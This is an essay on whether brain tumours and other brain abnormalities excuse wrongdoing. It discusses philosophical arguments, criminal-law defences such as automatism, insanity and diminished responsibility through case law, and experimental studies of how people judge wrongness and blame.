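McKenna's answer is less strange than it looks. Pereboom's Plum weighs his reasons, approves of his desire and could respond to a better reason if he had one, so the button does not override him as a seizure would. These details make it harder to be certain that he is blameless, although few people would be comfortable blaming him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics like Pereboom can still say that Plum's act reflects who he is, ask him to justify it and demand an apology, and they maintain that moral judgements would survive.

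### Causes and excuses

Unlike Pereboom's argument, the simpler one depends on tumours. The legal scholar Stephen Morse rejects its first step. In *Brain and Blame* (1996) he argued that a cause of behaviour, even a disease, is not in itself an excuse, but an incapacity for rationality is. On this view Whitman's tumour would clear him only if it took away his capacity for rationality.

Morse calls the idea that causes excuse people the "fundamental psycholegal error". He argues that if they did, everyone would have an excuse for everything, because all behaviour has causes. Harris would accept that result, but Morse takes it as a sign that the initial idea is wrong. In *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness*, Morse gives the example of a writer who switches on her lamp at dusk. The growing darkness caused her to do it, but there seems no reason to deny that she was responsible. We do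 excuse small children, although their behaviour has no more causes than an adult's. Some people try to avoid the conclusion that everyone is excused by saying that only some behaviour has causes, but Morse finds this wildly implausible.

A cause in the brain does not excuse an act merely because that cause is a disease. In *Avoiding Irrational NeuroLaw Exuberance*, Morse imagines a man so paranoid that he constantly scans his surroundings for threats. One day he notices a real attacker whom no normal person would have spotted, and defends himself with reasonable force. His illness helps explain what he did, but he needs no excuse because his act was justified. If the attack had been a delusion, he might have an excuse, but the excuse would be his irrationality rather than the disease itself.

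This answers the simpler argument well, but it does not refute Pereboom, who gives Plum the capacities Morse asks for. Morse thinks nobody will ever settle whether people can be responsible in a world where earlier events fix everything, though he finds it perfectly plausible that they can. He also says that a world without responsibility is not the legal and moral world we inhabit, but this gives a sceptic who thinks our world is unjust no reason to change their mind.

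### The man with the cyst

*Brain and Blame* applies the thesis to a man under the pseudonym Spyder Cystkopf. An extract from Kevin Davis's book about the case, in WTTW's *New Book Explores Murder Case that Brought Neuroscience to Court*, confirms that he was Herbert Weinstein, a 65-year-old retired advertising salesman living in Manhattan.

Morse told the story to the President's Council on Bioethics, an American government advisory body, in *Neuroscience, Brain, and Behavior VI* (2004). One evening in 1991 Weinstein and his wife Barbara were insulting each other's children from earlier marriages. He tended to withdraw from quarrels, which made her angrier, and she began to scratch him. He strangled her and threw her body out of a window twelve floors up to make her death look like suicide.

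Weinstein had a large fluid-filled cyst in one of the membranes around his brain. It pressed on the left frontal and temporal lobes, and a scan showed that the tissue there was using abnormally little glucose. A 1996 medical report, *Impulsive Homicide Associated With an Arachnoid Cyst and Unilateral Frontotemporal Cerebral Dysfunction*, describes a man with no history of violence who seemed emotionally blunted and had little insight into why he had killed. His lawyers argued that he was legally insane because he could not appreciate that the killing was wrong.

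In October 1992 the judge ruled that the jury could hear about the cyst and the scans, but no expert could tell them that such cysts cause violence. Eleven days later, on the morning jury selection was due to begin, Weinstein pleaded guilty to manslaughter. He received a sentence of 7 to 21 years and served more than 12. Rosen suggests that the prosecutors feared how the scans would affect a jury. Morse thinks Weinstein knew that a jury would convict him of murder. Nobody can tell who was right, because no jury considered his insanity defence.

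Morse concluded that "Spyder Cystkopf lost it", as people with healthy brains also do when they are angry. He granted that Weinstein might have kept his temper without the cyst, but thought that anyone who loses their temper might have kept it if they had had different parents. He saw nothing in Weinstein's history to suggest a serious problem with his reasoning.

Weinstein's peaceful history could also suggest that something abnormal happened to him that evening, but the cyst is an unlikely cause. The prosecutor called it congenital. If so, Weinstein had lived with it for more than sixty years without hurting anyone. He also refused an operation to drain it, yet committed no violence in prison. The cyst may have left him with less restraint than other people, but a bad upbringing might do the same. Davis said in a WYPR interview that the cyst helped Weinstein's family understand the killing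 a little but did not excuse him.

### Tumours and childhoods

If Morse is right, a tumour and a brutal childhood should count equally when they do equal damage to a person's capacities. Yet tumours seem to move people more. The governor's commission gave more weight to the violence of Whitman's father than to Whitman's own tumour, but the case became a standard example because of the tumour.

Better evidence of cause cannot explain why tumours in particular should excuse. *Law, Responsibility, and the Brain* (Mobbs, Lau and colleagues, 2007) cites research linking childhood maltreatment to abnormal development of the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, the regions discussed in tumour cases. Morse mentions a study in which men with both a history of childhood abuse and a genetic shortage of an enzyme had a risk of antisocial behaviour nine times as high. If that figure is right and the link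 is causal, about 89% (8/9) of the antisocial men in that group would not have become antisocial without the combination. Nobody has a comparable figure for any brain tumour. Morse still asks what the excuse is supposed to be, since a raised risk does not show that these men could not reason or control themselves.

Part of the difference is reasonable even on Morse's view. A scan does not depend on the defendant's word, and a tumour that appears shortly before a great change in someone's behaviour is a sign that he has lost some capacity. A bad childhood rarely produces such a clear change from earlier behaviour.

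Other parts of it are harder to defend. We can easily imagine Whitman without the tumour, because he lived without it for most of his life. It is much harder to imagine him without his father's influence, because it shaped him from the start. Pictures of the brain also affect our judgement in their own right. Morse told Rosen that neuroscience differs from older explanations of crime only in having "prettier pictures" and seeming more scientific. Mobbs and colleagues point out that some violent people may have unrecognised brain abnormalities, and that courts would hold them responsible. De Chenar's discovery of the tumour did not change what Whitman deserved.

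### New desires and old ones

The remaining question is whether it matters in itself that a tumour changes someone. Paedophilia is a useful comparison because it can be acquired or lifelong.

Scarpazza and colleagues studied both forms. For the lifelong form they pooled 20 brain-imaging experiments comparing 436 paedophiles with 449 other people. They found no abnormality consistent enough to pass their strict statistical test. The lifelong form must still have some basis in the brain, as every desire does, but these scans did not reveal a common one. The comparison groups also included 97 paedophiles who had not abused a child, so the desire does not make abuse inevitable.

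If the Virginia schoolteacher had a colleague who had felt the same urges since the age of 14, and both men made advances to a child, Pereboom would see no difference in what they deserved. The colleague would not have chosen his urges any more than the schoolteacher chose his tumour, and on Pereboom's view it does not matter whether the causes began to work recently or decades ago. Morse would ask about each man's capacities when he acted.

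The colleague's capacities are probably better than the schoolteacher's. Many patients with the acquired form, including the schoolteacher, had become disinhibited in other ways too, whereas the colleague may control himself well in everything else. The colleague has also had decades to learn to avoid being alone with children. The schoolteacher's urges began in middle age, and although he knew his conduct was wrong, he did not think he was ill. His weaker control and his failure to recognise his illness are good reasons to blame him less, and both concern what he was able to do.

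But the case of someone whose brain was damaged in infancy suggests that the schoolteacher would not have a better excuse just because his urges were new, if the two men were equally able to recognise what was happening and to stop themselves. According to Mobbs and colleagues, early damage to the orbitofrontal cortex seems to leave people with a poor grasp of moral and social rules. Such a person has no earlier self to differ from. If change were itself an excuse, he would have less of an excuse than the schoolteacher, although he may never have had the moral understanding that the schoolteacher kept.

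Someone may also change without having any excuse. Suppose a tumour cures a clerk of lifelong timidity but leaves his judgement and self-control as good as ever, and he uses his new confidence to rob his employer. He would never have dared to do it without the tumour, but he seems as much to blame as any other bold thief.

The change therefore matters mainly as evidence. Forty years of decent behaviour show that the schoolteacher could behave well with a healthy brain, and his sudden failure suggests that he had lost some of that ability. The change may also affect how far the act reflects his lifelong character, but that is a question of attributability and does not settle whether he deserves blame.

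### Whitman's case on each view

If Pereboom is right, Whitman did not deserve blame, but neither would a sniper with a healthy brain. Whether Whitman deserved blame would then not depend on whether the tumour contributed to the killings or reached his amygdala. The medical findings would matter only for judging how doctors might have helped him. Pereboom's argument therefore doesn't support the view that Whitman was a special case.

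In a discussion with Rosen, Morse accepted for the sake of argument that the tumour had made Whitman angrier. "Since when are anger and volatility excusing conditions?" he asked, and added that some people are angry because they had bad parents. Whitman may have been angry for both reasons. In Morse's view, the tumour and the father's violence could both excuse Whitman only to the extent that they damaged his capacity for rationality. *Rationality required for responsibility, prof says* (The Dartmouth, 2009) reports Morse's view that anyone who was reasonably rational at the time of a crime is responsible for it, whatever the state of their brain and however they grew up.

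Whitman bought weapons, invented cover stories and, as Nautilus observes, kept some semblance of rationality and self-reflection to the end. This counts strongly against excusing him on Morse's test, but rationality involves more than choosing effective means. Scientific American's *How Responsible are Killers with Brain Damage?* treats his letters as evidence that he was losing his grasp of good, bad and other people. Since every act has a cause in the brain, the article recommends asking which psychological capacities an injury has impaired. This is close to Morse's own question, and someone could accept his principle and still think that Whitman had a partial excuse. That excuse would come from how Whitman was reasoning when he decided that killing Kathy would spare her suffering. A man who reasoned the same way, and was equally unable to reason better, would have the same excuse even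 if a pathologist found nothing wrong with his brain.

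## How do courts separate the act from the guilt?

Whitman died on the tower, so no court decided whether his tumour excused him. But courts have decided other cases in which someone with a diseased brain became violent. Defence lawyers in these cases usually make one of three arguments: that the defendant did not really act, because he had no control over his body (automatism); that he acted but was insane, and so is not guilty; or that he is guilty, but of something less than murder, because illness diminished his responsibility.

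Lawyers divide most serious crimes into a guilty act and a guilty mind. Pernu and Elzein cite the traditional principle that a harmful act does not make someone guilty unless their mind was guilty too. Someone who moves like an automaton has not committed the guilty act, whereas an insane defendant usually did commit the act he is accused of. Reed's seizure and his delusion differ in much the same way. But judges also have to consider what a defendant may do after the trial, and this concern often influences their decisions as much as any view about blame.

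### Automatism

In 1955 an English jury acquitted Stanley Charlson, a devoted father who, without any motive, had hit his ten-year-old son on the head with a mallet and thrown him into a river. Medical evidence suggested that he might have a brain tumour, which could cause sudden, uncontrollable violence, but nobody confirmed it. His lawyers pleaded automatism, not insanity. In the summing-up quoted in *Regina v Charlson*, the judge, Barry J, compared a man whom disease has deprived of control to one in an epileptic fit, who does not know what he is doing. If Charlson's actions were automatic in that way, he was not guilty.

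The comparison was loose, because a man in a violent outburst may know that he is hitting his son even if he cannot stop. But the prosecution had to prove that Charlson knew what he was doing, so the jurors could acquit him if they doubted it.

The next year another English court tried a man named Kemp, who had attacked his wife with a hammer. He too was of excellent character and had no motive. Hardened arteries had affected the blood supply to his brain, and he was not conscious of picking up the hammer or using it. His lawyers also pleaded only automatism, but the judge, Devlin J, ruled that hardened arteries were a "disease of the mind", a legal term from the rules on insanity. According to *Notes of Cases*, a law journal's commentary on the case, he reasoned that it did not matter whether the disease was physical or mental, because the law concerns reason, memory and understanding, not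 the brain. The jury found Kemp guilty but insane, so he was liable to detention, whereas Charlson had gone free.

The House of Lords, then the highest British court, considered the defences of insanity and automatism in *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961). George Bratty had strangled an 18-year-old woman, Josephine Fitzsimmons, with her own stocking. He told the police that "some terrible feeling" had come over him, followed by a sort of blackness. The only cause his doctors could suggest was psychomotor epilepsy, a kind of seizure in which a person may move about without full awareness. The jury rejected his plea of insanity, and he appealed because the judge had not let them consider automatism. The Lords dismissed his appeal. The only evidence that he had been unconscious was evidence of a disease of the mind, so when the jury rejected insanity, they also rejected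 the only basis for automatism.

The judge Lord Denning defined an involuntary act as one done by the muscles without any control by the mind, such as a spasm, or by a person who is not conscious of what he is doing, such as a sleepwalker. He said an act is not involuntary merely because the person has forgotten it or could not resist the impulse, so the Virginia schoolteacher could not have pleaded automatism, however strong his urges were.

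Denning thought that Devlin had been right about Kemp, and he rejected Barry's apparent assumption that epilepsy and brain tumours are not diseases of the mind. In his view, any mental disorder that has led to violence and is likely to recur is a disease of the mind, because an outright acquittal would leave the man free to do it again. He also thought that prosecutors may raise insanity when the defence has not, and that they have a duty to do so rather than let a dangerous person go. These are reasons for keeping someone in hospital, but they do not help to explain why two equally unconscious men should receive different verdicts, since the risk of a second attack is not evidence of a person's state of mind during the first.

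In the 1980s the House of Lords heard *Regina v Sullivan*, the case of an epileptic man who had injured someone during a seizure. Lord Diplock adopted Devlin's account of the mind and said that it makes no difference whether the impairment has a physical cause or whether it soon passes. An English court would therefore probably call Reed insane if he shot Cole during an epileptic seizure, even though that version is the clearest example of someone not acting at all.

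The label changes who has to prove what. If a defendant has evidence that he was concussed, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he acted voluntarily. If his only explanation is a disease of the mind, he must prove that he was probably insane. Jurors who think there is a 40 per cent chance that the defendant was unconscious should therefore acquit him if the alleged cause is a blow to the head, but convict him if it is a tumour.

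Automatism also requires an almost total loss of control. In *Watmore v Jenkins* (1962), magistrates acquitted a diabetic motorist who said his blood sugar had fallen too low while he was driving. The appeal judges disagreed because the evidence did not show a complete destruction of voluntary control.

### The sleepwalker who drove 23 kilometres

Kenneth Parks, aged 23, successfully pleaded automatism in Canada. In the early hours of 24 May 1987, he drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people. He had lost money betting and had stolen some $30,000 from his employer, but his parents-in-law had stood by him, and he was due to have supper with them that day to discuss his problems.

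Five doctors testified that Parks had been sleepwalking. One of them, Frank Ervin, explained that in deep sleep the cortex, which controls thought and voluntary movement, is practically in a coma, while older, deeper brain structures can still move the body. The prosecution had its own experts in court but called none of them. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder.

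In *R. v. Parks* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal. Justice La Forest treated automatism as part of the question whether there was a guilty act, not as an excuse for one. He then considered two tests judges use to decide whether a disease of the mind caused the automatism. The first is whether the cause lay in the person's own make-up rather than in an outside event such as a blow, and the second is whether the condition is likely to make him dangerous again. He thought the first test worked badly for sleep, where internal and external causes are hard to separate. On the second, a sleep specialist had testified that he knew of no violent sleepwalker who had been violent again. Chief Justice Lamer was still uneasy about freeing Parks without any safeguard and wanted the trial judge to consider an order to keep the peace, but most of the court refused.

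English judges had reached the opposite result in 1991 in the case of a man called Burgess, who hit a sleeping friend on the head with a video recorder and said that he had been asleep too. His doctors described a brain abnormality that could recur, so the court held that he was insane. Lamer attributed the difference to the medical evidence. Canadian law has since moved closer to the English approach. In *R. v. Luedecke*, the Ontario Court of Appeal explains that judges must now start by presuming that a disease of the mind caused the automatism, unless the evidence persuades them otherwise. In their 1993 paper *R. v. Parks*, Spitz and Grant complained that the Supreme Court had not satisfactorily clarified the test. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, calls the English cases on automatism incoherent on its page *The defence of insanity*.

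A tumour is part of the patient's body and may keep affecting him until surgeons remove it. So under either test, a patient with a tumour who attacks someone while unconscious will usually have to plead insanity. A patient who was conscious must also plead insanity, unless he can plead diminished responsibility.

### Insanity

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tories were persecuting him, shot dead the prime minister's secretary. The jury acquitted him on the ground of insanity. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges questions about the defence. Their answers, which appear in *M'Naghten's Case*, became known as the M'Naghten rules. Under these rules, a defendant who pleads insanity must prove that a disease of the mind caused a defect of reason, and that because of this defect he did not know "the nature and quality of the act" or did not know that it was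 wrong.

The judges also said that a person who is sane apart from one delusion should be judged as if the delusion were true. A man who kills because he wrongly thinks that someone is about to kill him is excused, but a man who kills in revenge for an imaginary injury is not, if he knew that he was breaking the law. Under this rule, Reed would be excused if he thought that Cole was attacking him, but not if he thought that Cole had mocked him on the radio and knew that he was breaking the law. M'Naghten himself might have been convicted under this rule.

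Much of the dispute since then has been about the meaning of "wrong". A killer may know that the law forbids the act and still be convinced that it is morally right. In an example by the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, a mother kills a child she loves because she has an insane delusion that God has ordered the sacrifice. She is legally insane if "wrong" means morally wrong, and guilty if it means illegal. English courts take it to mean illegal. In *R v Windle* (1952), a man with a mental illness gave his wife, who often talked of suicide, a fatal dose of aspirin. He told the police that he supposed they would hang him for it. His insanity defence failed because this remark showed that he knew the killing was illegal.

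The M'Naghten rules give no defence to a defendant who knew what he was doing, knew it was wrong and could not stop. From the nineteenth century some American states allowed a defence for such people. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars, included a broader test in its Model Penal Code, a draft for states to copy. Under this test, a person is not responsible if, because of mental disease or defect, he "lacks substantial capacity" either to appreciate the wrongfulness of his conduct (or its "criminality", if the state prefers that word) or to conform his conduct to the law. He need not have lost the capacity completely. The word "appreciate" also allows a jury to consider whether a defendant who can recite the rule against killing grasps its moral weight. Weinstein's lawyers relied on this idea in the cyst case. The code excludes people whose only abnormality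 is repeated antisocial conduct, and many states follow it in denying the defence to psychopaths.

It is hard to prove whether a defendant could control himself, but his behaviour on other occasions may help. Italian courts consider whether a defendant had the capacity to understand and to will. Scarpazza, Ferracuti and colleagues (2018), in *The charm of structural neuroimaging in insanity evaluations*, describe two Italian killers with damage to both frontal lobes. One had lost his marriage and kept losing jobs after a car accident, and had served a year in prison for sexual offences. In 2014 he killed a jogger near a main road, where people might easily have seen him. When psychologists tested him, he still could not suppress automatic responses, and the judge held that he was not responsible.

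The other, Gianfranco Stevanin, suffocated six prostitutes during extreme sexual activity. Experts at first thought that his injury prevented him from stopping once he had begun. It then emerged that he had regularly done the same things with his fiancée without killing her. His injury could no longer mitigate his responsibility, although his scans and test results had not changed.

In 1982 a Washington jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. Congress then removed inability to control oneself as a defence in federal law. Texas had a similar defence from 1974 until it abolished it in 1983, as the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals has noted.

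Kansas has gone further, allowing mental illness as a defence only if it prevented the defendant from forming the intent that the crime requires. James Kahler shot dead his wife, her grandmother and his two teenage daughters. His lawyers tried to show that severe depression had kept him from forming the intent to kill. The jury convicted him and sentenced him to death.

Kahler's lawyers argued that the U.S. Constitution requires states to acquit anyone whose illness kept them from telling right from wrong. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that courts and legislatures had used too many different tests of insanity for any one of them to count as fundamental. Sixteen states, including Texas, look at whether the defendant knew that the act was illegal, so a constitutional rule based on knowledge of moral wrong would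 have overturned their laws as well.

Justice Breyer, dissenting, compared a man who shot someone because he thought the victim was a dog with a man who shot someone because he thought a dog had ordered him to. The Kansas rule clears only the first, since the second intended to kill a human being. Breyer thought this missed the point of the defence, and observed that a lion stalks its prey intentionally without committing a crime.

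Kagan answered that in Kansas a convicted defendant can still use any evidence of illness to argue for a lighter sentence, and that the judge may send him to a mental health facility instead of a prison. This answer is only partly satisfying, because even if Breyer's second killer ends up in the same ward as someone another state acquitted, Kansas has still convicted him of murder. He may also be executed, since the jury can decide that his illness doesn't justify a lighter sentence, as Kahler's jury did.

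### Diminished responsibility

Patrick Byrne killed a young woman in a Birmingham hostel and mutilated her body. Doctors agreed that he had violent sexual desires that he found very difficult or impossible to control. He knew what he was doing and that it was wrong, so he was not insane under the M'Naghten rules. But since 1957 English law had included a partial defence of diminished responsibility, which reduces murder to manslaughter. In 1960 the Court of Criminal Appeal held that this defence could cover an abnormal inability to control oneself, and replaced Byrne's murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Denning had this case in mind when he said in *Bratty* that "I couldn't help myself" might count towards diminished responsibility, although it is not a defence in itself.

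Parliament rewrote the defence in 2009. The defendant must now prove that:

- he had an abnormality of mental functioning that arose from a recognised medical condition;
- it substantially impaired his ability to understand the nature of his conduct, to form a rational judgement or to exercise self-control;
- it explains the killing, which means that it caused the killing or was a significant factor in causing it.

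In *R v Golds* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that an impairment is not "substantial" just because it is more than trivial.

Diminished responsibility lets a court find that a person killed unlawfully and is to blame, but less so than a murderer. Of the legal defences, it is the closest to Brink's idea of a partial excuse. English law applies it only to murder, which carries a compulsory life sentence. The defence reduces the conviction to manslaughter, for which judges can match the sentence to the degree of impairment and the danger the person poses. In Byrne's case, the court replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter but kept the life sentence. Swiss law has a finer scale, and experts can describe a defendant's responsibility for any crime as mildly, moderately or severely reduced, or as absent.

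### Whitman on trial

Suppose police had captured Whitman alive, doctors had found his tumour, and prosecutors had charged him with murdering his victims. An automatism defence would have failed at once, because he loaded his guns, took aim and stopped to write notes. Under Denning's definition, an irresistible impulse would not have made these acts involuntary. The table shows how he might have fared with the other defences.

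| Test | The fact that decides it | Probable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M'Naghten rules | He lied to people who might have stopped him | Guilty of murder |
| Model Penal Code | He resisted his impulses for four months, but described them as overwhelming | Uncertain, and dependent on who must prove what |
| Present Texas law | He knew that the police would try to stop him | Guilty of murder |
| English diminished responsibility | Nobody could show that a medical condition had contributed to the killings | Guilty of murder, unless doctors found better evidence |

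Under the M'Naghten rules, Whitman's lawyers would have had to show that the tumour had affected his reason, not just that it was there, to establish a disease of the mind. But he knew the nature of his acts, since he wrote "Both Dead" after the first two killings. The stories he told his wife's and mother's employers, the gun shop and the university guard are good evidence that he also knew he was breaking the law. His best argument would have concerned his wife and mother, because he wrote that he was sparing them suffering, a reason he did not give for shooting strangers. An English court would have rejected that argument, as in *Windle*, because he knew the killings were illegal. A court that took "wrong" to mean morally wrong might have let the jury consider it, but Whitman wrote that he was very upset at having killed his mother and left it to God to judge him, which does not sound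 like a man sure that he had done right.

Whitman would have had his best chance of an acquittal under the Model Penal Code. His lawyers could have cited his visit to Heatly, his account of violent impulses and the tumour to argue that he lacked substantial capacity to control himself. Prosecutors would have replied that he waited from March to August, and that on the last evening he put his letter aside and chatted with friends, which showed that he, like Stevanin, could stop. The burden of proof might have been decisive, because under the code as drafted, once there is some evidence of insanity, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The commission's view that the tumour "conceivably" contributed might have left jurors in doubt. It would not have been enough in a state where the defendant must prove that he was probably insane.

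Under the Texas Legislature's current *Penal Code*, Whitman would have to prove that, as a result of severe mental disease or defect, he did not know that his conduct was wrong. Texas courts take "wrong" to mean illegal, so he would fail again because of his lies. Whether he could control himself would be irrelevant. The code still uses the word "know", but a bill titled *An Act relating to the insanity defense in a criminal case* would change it to "appreciate" and cover a defendant who did not appreciate that his conduct was "either legally or morally wrong". Whitman's letter about Kathy would then matter much more.

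In England, a glioblastoma would easily count as a recognised medical condition. The letter about Kathy is also fair evidence that Whitman's ability to form a rational judgement was impaired, though it is weaker evidence of his state of mind when he shot people from the tower. The link between the illness and the killings would be harder to prove, because Whitman would have to show that the tumour was probably a significant factor, and the commission could say only that it might have been one. Had he survived that day, the tumour might have killed him before a verdict if it was left untreated. But psychiatrists could have examined him for depression and other illnesses, and surgeons could have removed some of the tumour and watched for a change, as they did with the Virginia schoolteacher. A jury might then have had grounds to convict him of manslaughter for some or all of the killings.

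### A Swiss patient with a glioblastoma

*When forensic psychiatry clashes with jurisdiction* (D'Imperio, Delessert and colleagues, 2026) describes a real man in Switzerland whose position was close to the one imagined for Whitman. He was 68, lived alone, and had worked as a nurse, a carpenter and a primary school teacher. In April 2021 he began to have seizures and became impulsive, irritable and suspicious of doctors. By 2022 he faced accusations of threatening and defaming relatives, colleagues and politicians. A brain scan that year showed nothing wrong, so a psychiatric illness seemed the most likely explanation.

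His condition worsened over the next two years. He believed the people treating him were conspiring with politicians and judges, and he injured a nurse. He refused nearly all medication and tests, including another scan. By 2024 the allegations also included minor bodily harm and a sexual assault on a woman, which he strongly denied.

That year a psychiatric expert diagnosed a personality disorder with paranoid delusional features. The man appealed against the diagnosis, saying he had no psychotic disorder. Soon afterwards he finally agreed to a scan, which revealed a tumour, and a biopsy confirmed a glioblastoma. In a second report, experts ruled out a primary psychiatric illness and diagnosed a personality change caused by brain disease. They attributed his disturbed behaviour directly to the tumour and considered him not at all responsible, because the disease had affected both his understanding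 and his control of his will.

He remained in custody all the same. He had been held on a psychiatric ward while prosecutors investigated, and the staff could not find him a place in a more suitable secure unit. He was still awaiting judgment in 2025. He chose to defend himself without a lawyer, and the experts thought he understood the proceedings well enough. He took up drawing, and compared himself to a fish in a Neapolitan song caught up in a violent misunderstanding. He gradually came to accept, at least in part, that he had a brain disease, but he did not accept the accusations.

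The scan changed the diagnosis, the prognosis and the experts' view of his responsibility. It also changed what a court is likely to do with him, since Swiss courts usually order treatment or protective measures instead of punishment for someone who was not responsible. It did not change what he had done or make him less likely to hurt someone, and it could not show whether the sexual assault took place. He became more willing to talk to his therapists but still refused most drugs.

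It is less clear that the scan should have changed so much. The man's symptoms were the same before and after it, and responsibility depends on what he could understand and control. A frontal lobe tumour does make it more credible that he had lost control of himself, and that his behaviour did not simply reflect a difficult character. But D'Imperio and colleagues describe his overall impairment as moderate to severe, which may not amount to a complete loss of responsibility. They also warn that biological explanations sway people's judgements about responsibility more than social ones do.

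The timing also raises doubt about how much the tumour explains. Some of the alleged threats and defamation date from 2022, when his scan was clear, so the tumour is a better explanation for his conduct in 2024 than for his earlier conduct. The seizures suggest that something was already wrong in 2021, but nobody knows what. D'Imperio and colleagues also place the tumour in the temporal lobe in one passage and the frontal lobe in others. An expert's finding is only evidence, so a court may still reach its own view.

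### What an insanity verdict says about the act

An English jury may return an insanity verdict only if it is satisfied that the defendant did the act he is charged with. From 1883 to 1964 the verdict was "guilty but insane", although judges treated it as an acquittal. It is now "not guilty by reason of insanity". Neither wording means that the act was permissible. Justification is a different defence, and a jury that accepts self-defence acquits the defendant without mentioning his mind. The legal theorist Hurd (1999) argues in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability* that the law should treat excused actions as wrong actions done without culpability, which is also the standard view among philosophers.

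But not all insanity verdicts fit that description. The mother in Cardozo's example intended to kill her child, and the verdict excuses her. The first killer in Breyer's example thought he was shooting a dog and did not intend to kill anyone, so he is more like a hunter who mistakes a man for a deer. Kemp was not conscious, and by Denning's account his act was involuntary. A jury might find any of the three insane, but the verdict would not show whether the defendant had an excuse for a wrong act, had made a mistake or had not acted at all.

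An insanity verdict usually leads to confinement because judges and legislators designed it for people who may be dangerous. Denning wanted defendants like Kemp kept in a secure hospital to protect others. Kagan noted that a defendant acquitted because he could not tell right from wrong will almost always go to a mental health facility. English judges once had to order detention after every such verdict. Since 1991 they have been able to choose supervision in the community or an absolute discharge in most cases other than murder.

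A defendant may prefer a conviction to being called "insane" and facing possible confinement. Sullivan, the epileptic man whose case reached the House of Lords, was charged with causing grievous bodily harm. When the trial judge ruled that his seizure amounted to insanity, he pleaded guilty to a lesser assault and received probation. He was probably no more to blame for his seizure than Reed was, but he accepted a conviction to avoid the risk of being sent to hospital.

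## Do people judge the act and the person separately?

Lawyers and philosophers often say that an act was wrong but the person who did it was not to blame. If other people think the same way, they should rate Reed's shooting of Cole as equally wrong in the malice and tumour versions, but blame him less in the tumour version. A psychologist could test this by giving each version to different people and asking them both how wrong the shooting was and how much Reed was to blame. But most researchers who have used stories about a wrongdoer with a brain abnormality have asked only about blame or punishment. The best evidence on wrongness comes from experiments whose stories involve no brain abnormality.

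### Harm and intention

For *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) wrote eight short stories, each with eight versions. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will reach it, and whether it does. Each participant, recruited through a website, read one version of every story and answered one of four questions about all of them on a seven-point scale: how wrong the behaviour was, how forbidden it was, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment the person deserved. Cushman had 160 people for each question, and 1,120 in his first three experiments.

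The table shows how much of the variation in people's average ratings each factor explained.

| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Cushman found that people thought Jenny's behaviour about equally wrong whether or not the hand was burnt, but blamed her more if it was. The law often works like this too. In his example from Massachusetts, a drunk driver who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while one who kills a girl faces at least two and a half years in prison. Kupfer et al. (2026) restate his finding in *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgement.

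So people do treat "wrong" and "to blame" as different questions, but not in the way an excuse requires. Cushman's participants gave the outcome more weight when they judged blame than when they judged wrongness, including when the harm was accidental. An excuse concerns the agent's mind and is supposed to affect only blame, but in Cushman's results the agent's mind mattered even more to wrongness than to blame. His participants would probably have said that Reed did hardly anything wrong in the unloaded gun version but deserved a little blame, which is nearly the reverse of "wrong but not culpable".

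Cushman's participants may have been using the word "wrong" differently from philosophers. Someone asked "How wrong was Jenny's behaviour?" may take the question to include what she was trying to do. Cushman also varied only the characters' beliefs and wishes. Nobody in his stories had lost the capacity to understand or control what they did, so he did not test the kind of excuse that a tumour might provide.

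### Brain abnormalities and blame

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether a cause in the brain excuses people more than other causes do. In 2005 John Monterosso, Edward Royzman and Barry Schwartz asked students and suburban residents about bad behaviour that had either a physiological explanation, such as a chemical imbalance, or one in the person's experience, such as abusive parents. The physiological explanations excused people more. But *Responsibility and the brain sciences* (De Brigard, Mandelbaum and Ripley, 2009) found that people excused an action no more when its causes were described in neurological terms than in psychological terms. Participants in that study still held people less than fully responsible for acts with wholly neurological causes.

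Both results could be right. A chemical imbalance and a cruel childhood are different causes, whereas a neurological and a psychological description may describe the same cause. People may excuse someone more for having a disease than for having had a bad life, yet not excuse them more when the same cause is described in terms of the brain.

Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019) ran the experiment closest to Reed's case, reported in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*. They asked 330 Americans to imagine judging a man who was guilty of sexually assaulting a neighbour. Some participants read that neurologists had found a large tumour in the region of his brain that controls impulses. Others read that psychologists had diagnosed him with an impulse control disorder, and a third group read that he had no mental health problems.

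On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the man with the tumour about 5.3 on average for blameworthiness, and the man with the psychological diagnosis about 6.0. They also thought the man with the tumour was less able to stop himself (4.1 against 4.8) and that his crime was less an expression of his character (4.1 against 5.0). In the terms used earlier, the tumour reduced both accountability and attributability. Mindful's *My Brain Made Me Do It* says that most people absolve someone whose choices seem to come from a tumour. Allen's participants were far from absolving the man with the tumour, since his blame score of 5.3 is well above the middle of the scale.

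Allen and colleagues asked how wrong the man's conduct was, but they combined the answers with ratings of responsibility, blame, desert, control and free will into a single score. They could do this because people who rated one of these highly tended to rate the others highly. This suggests that participants didn't distinguish sharply between wrongness and blame. But someone who finds sexual assault especially horrifying may give high ratings on everything, and could still think that a tumour affects only blame. To find out whether the tumour affected judgements of wrongness, we would need the separate wrongness ratings for the man with the tumour and the man without it.

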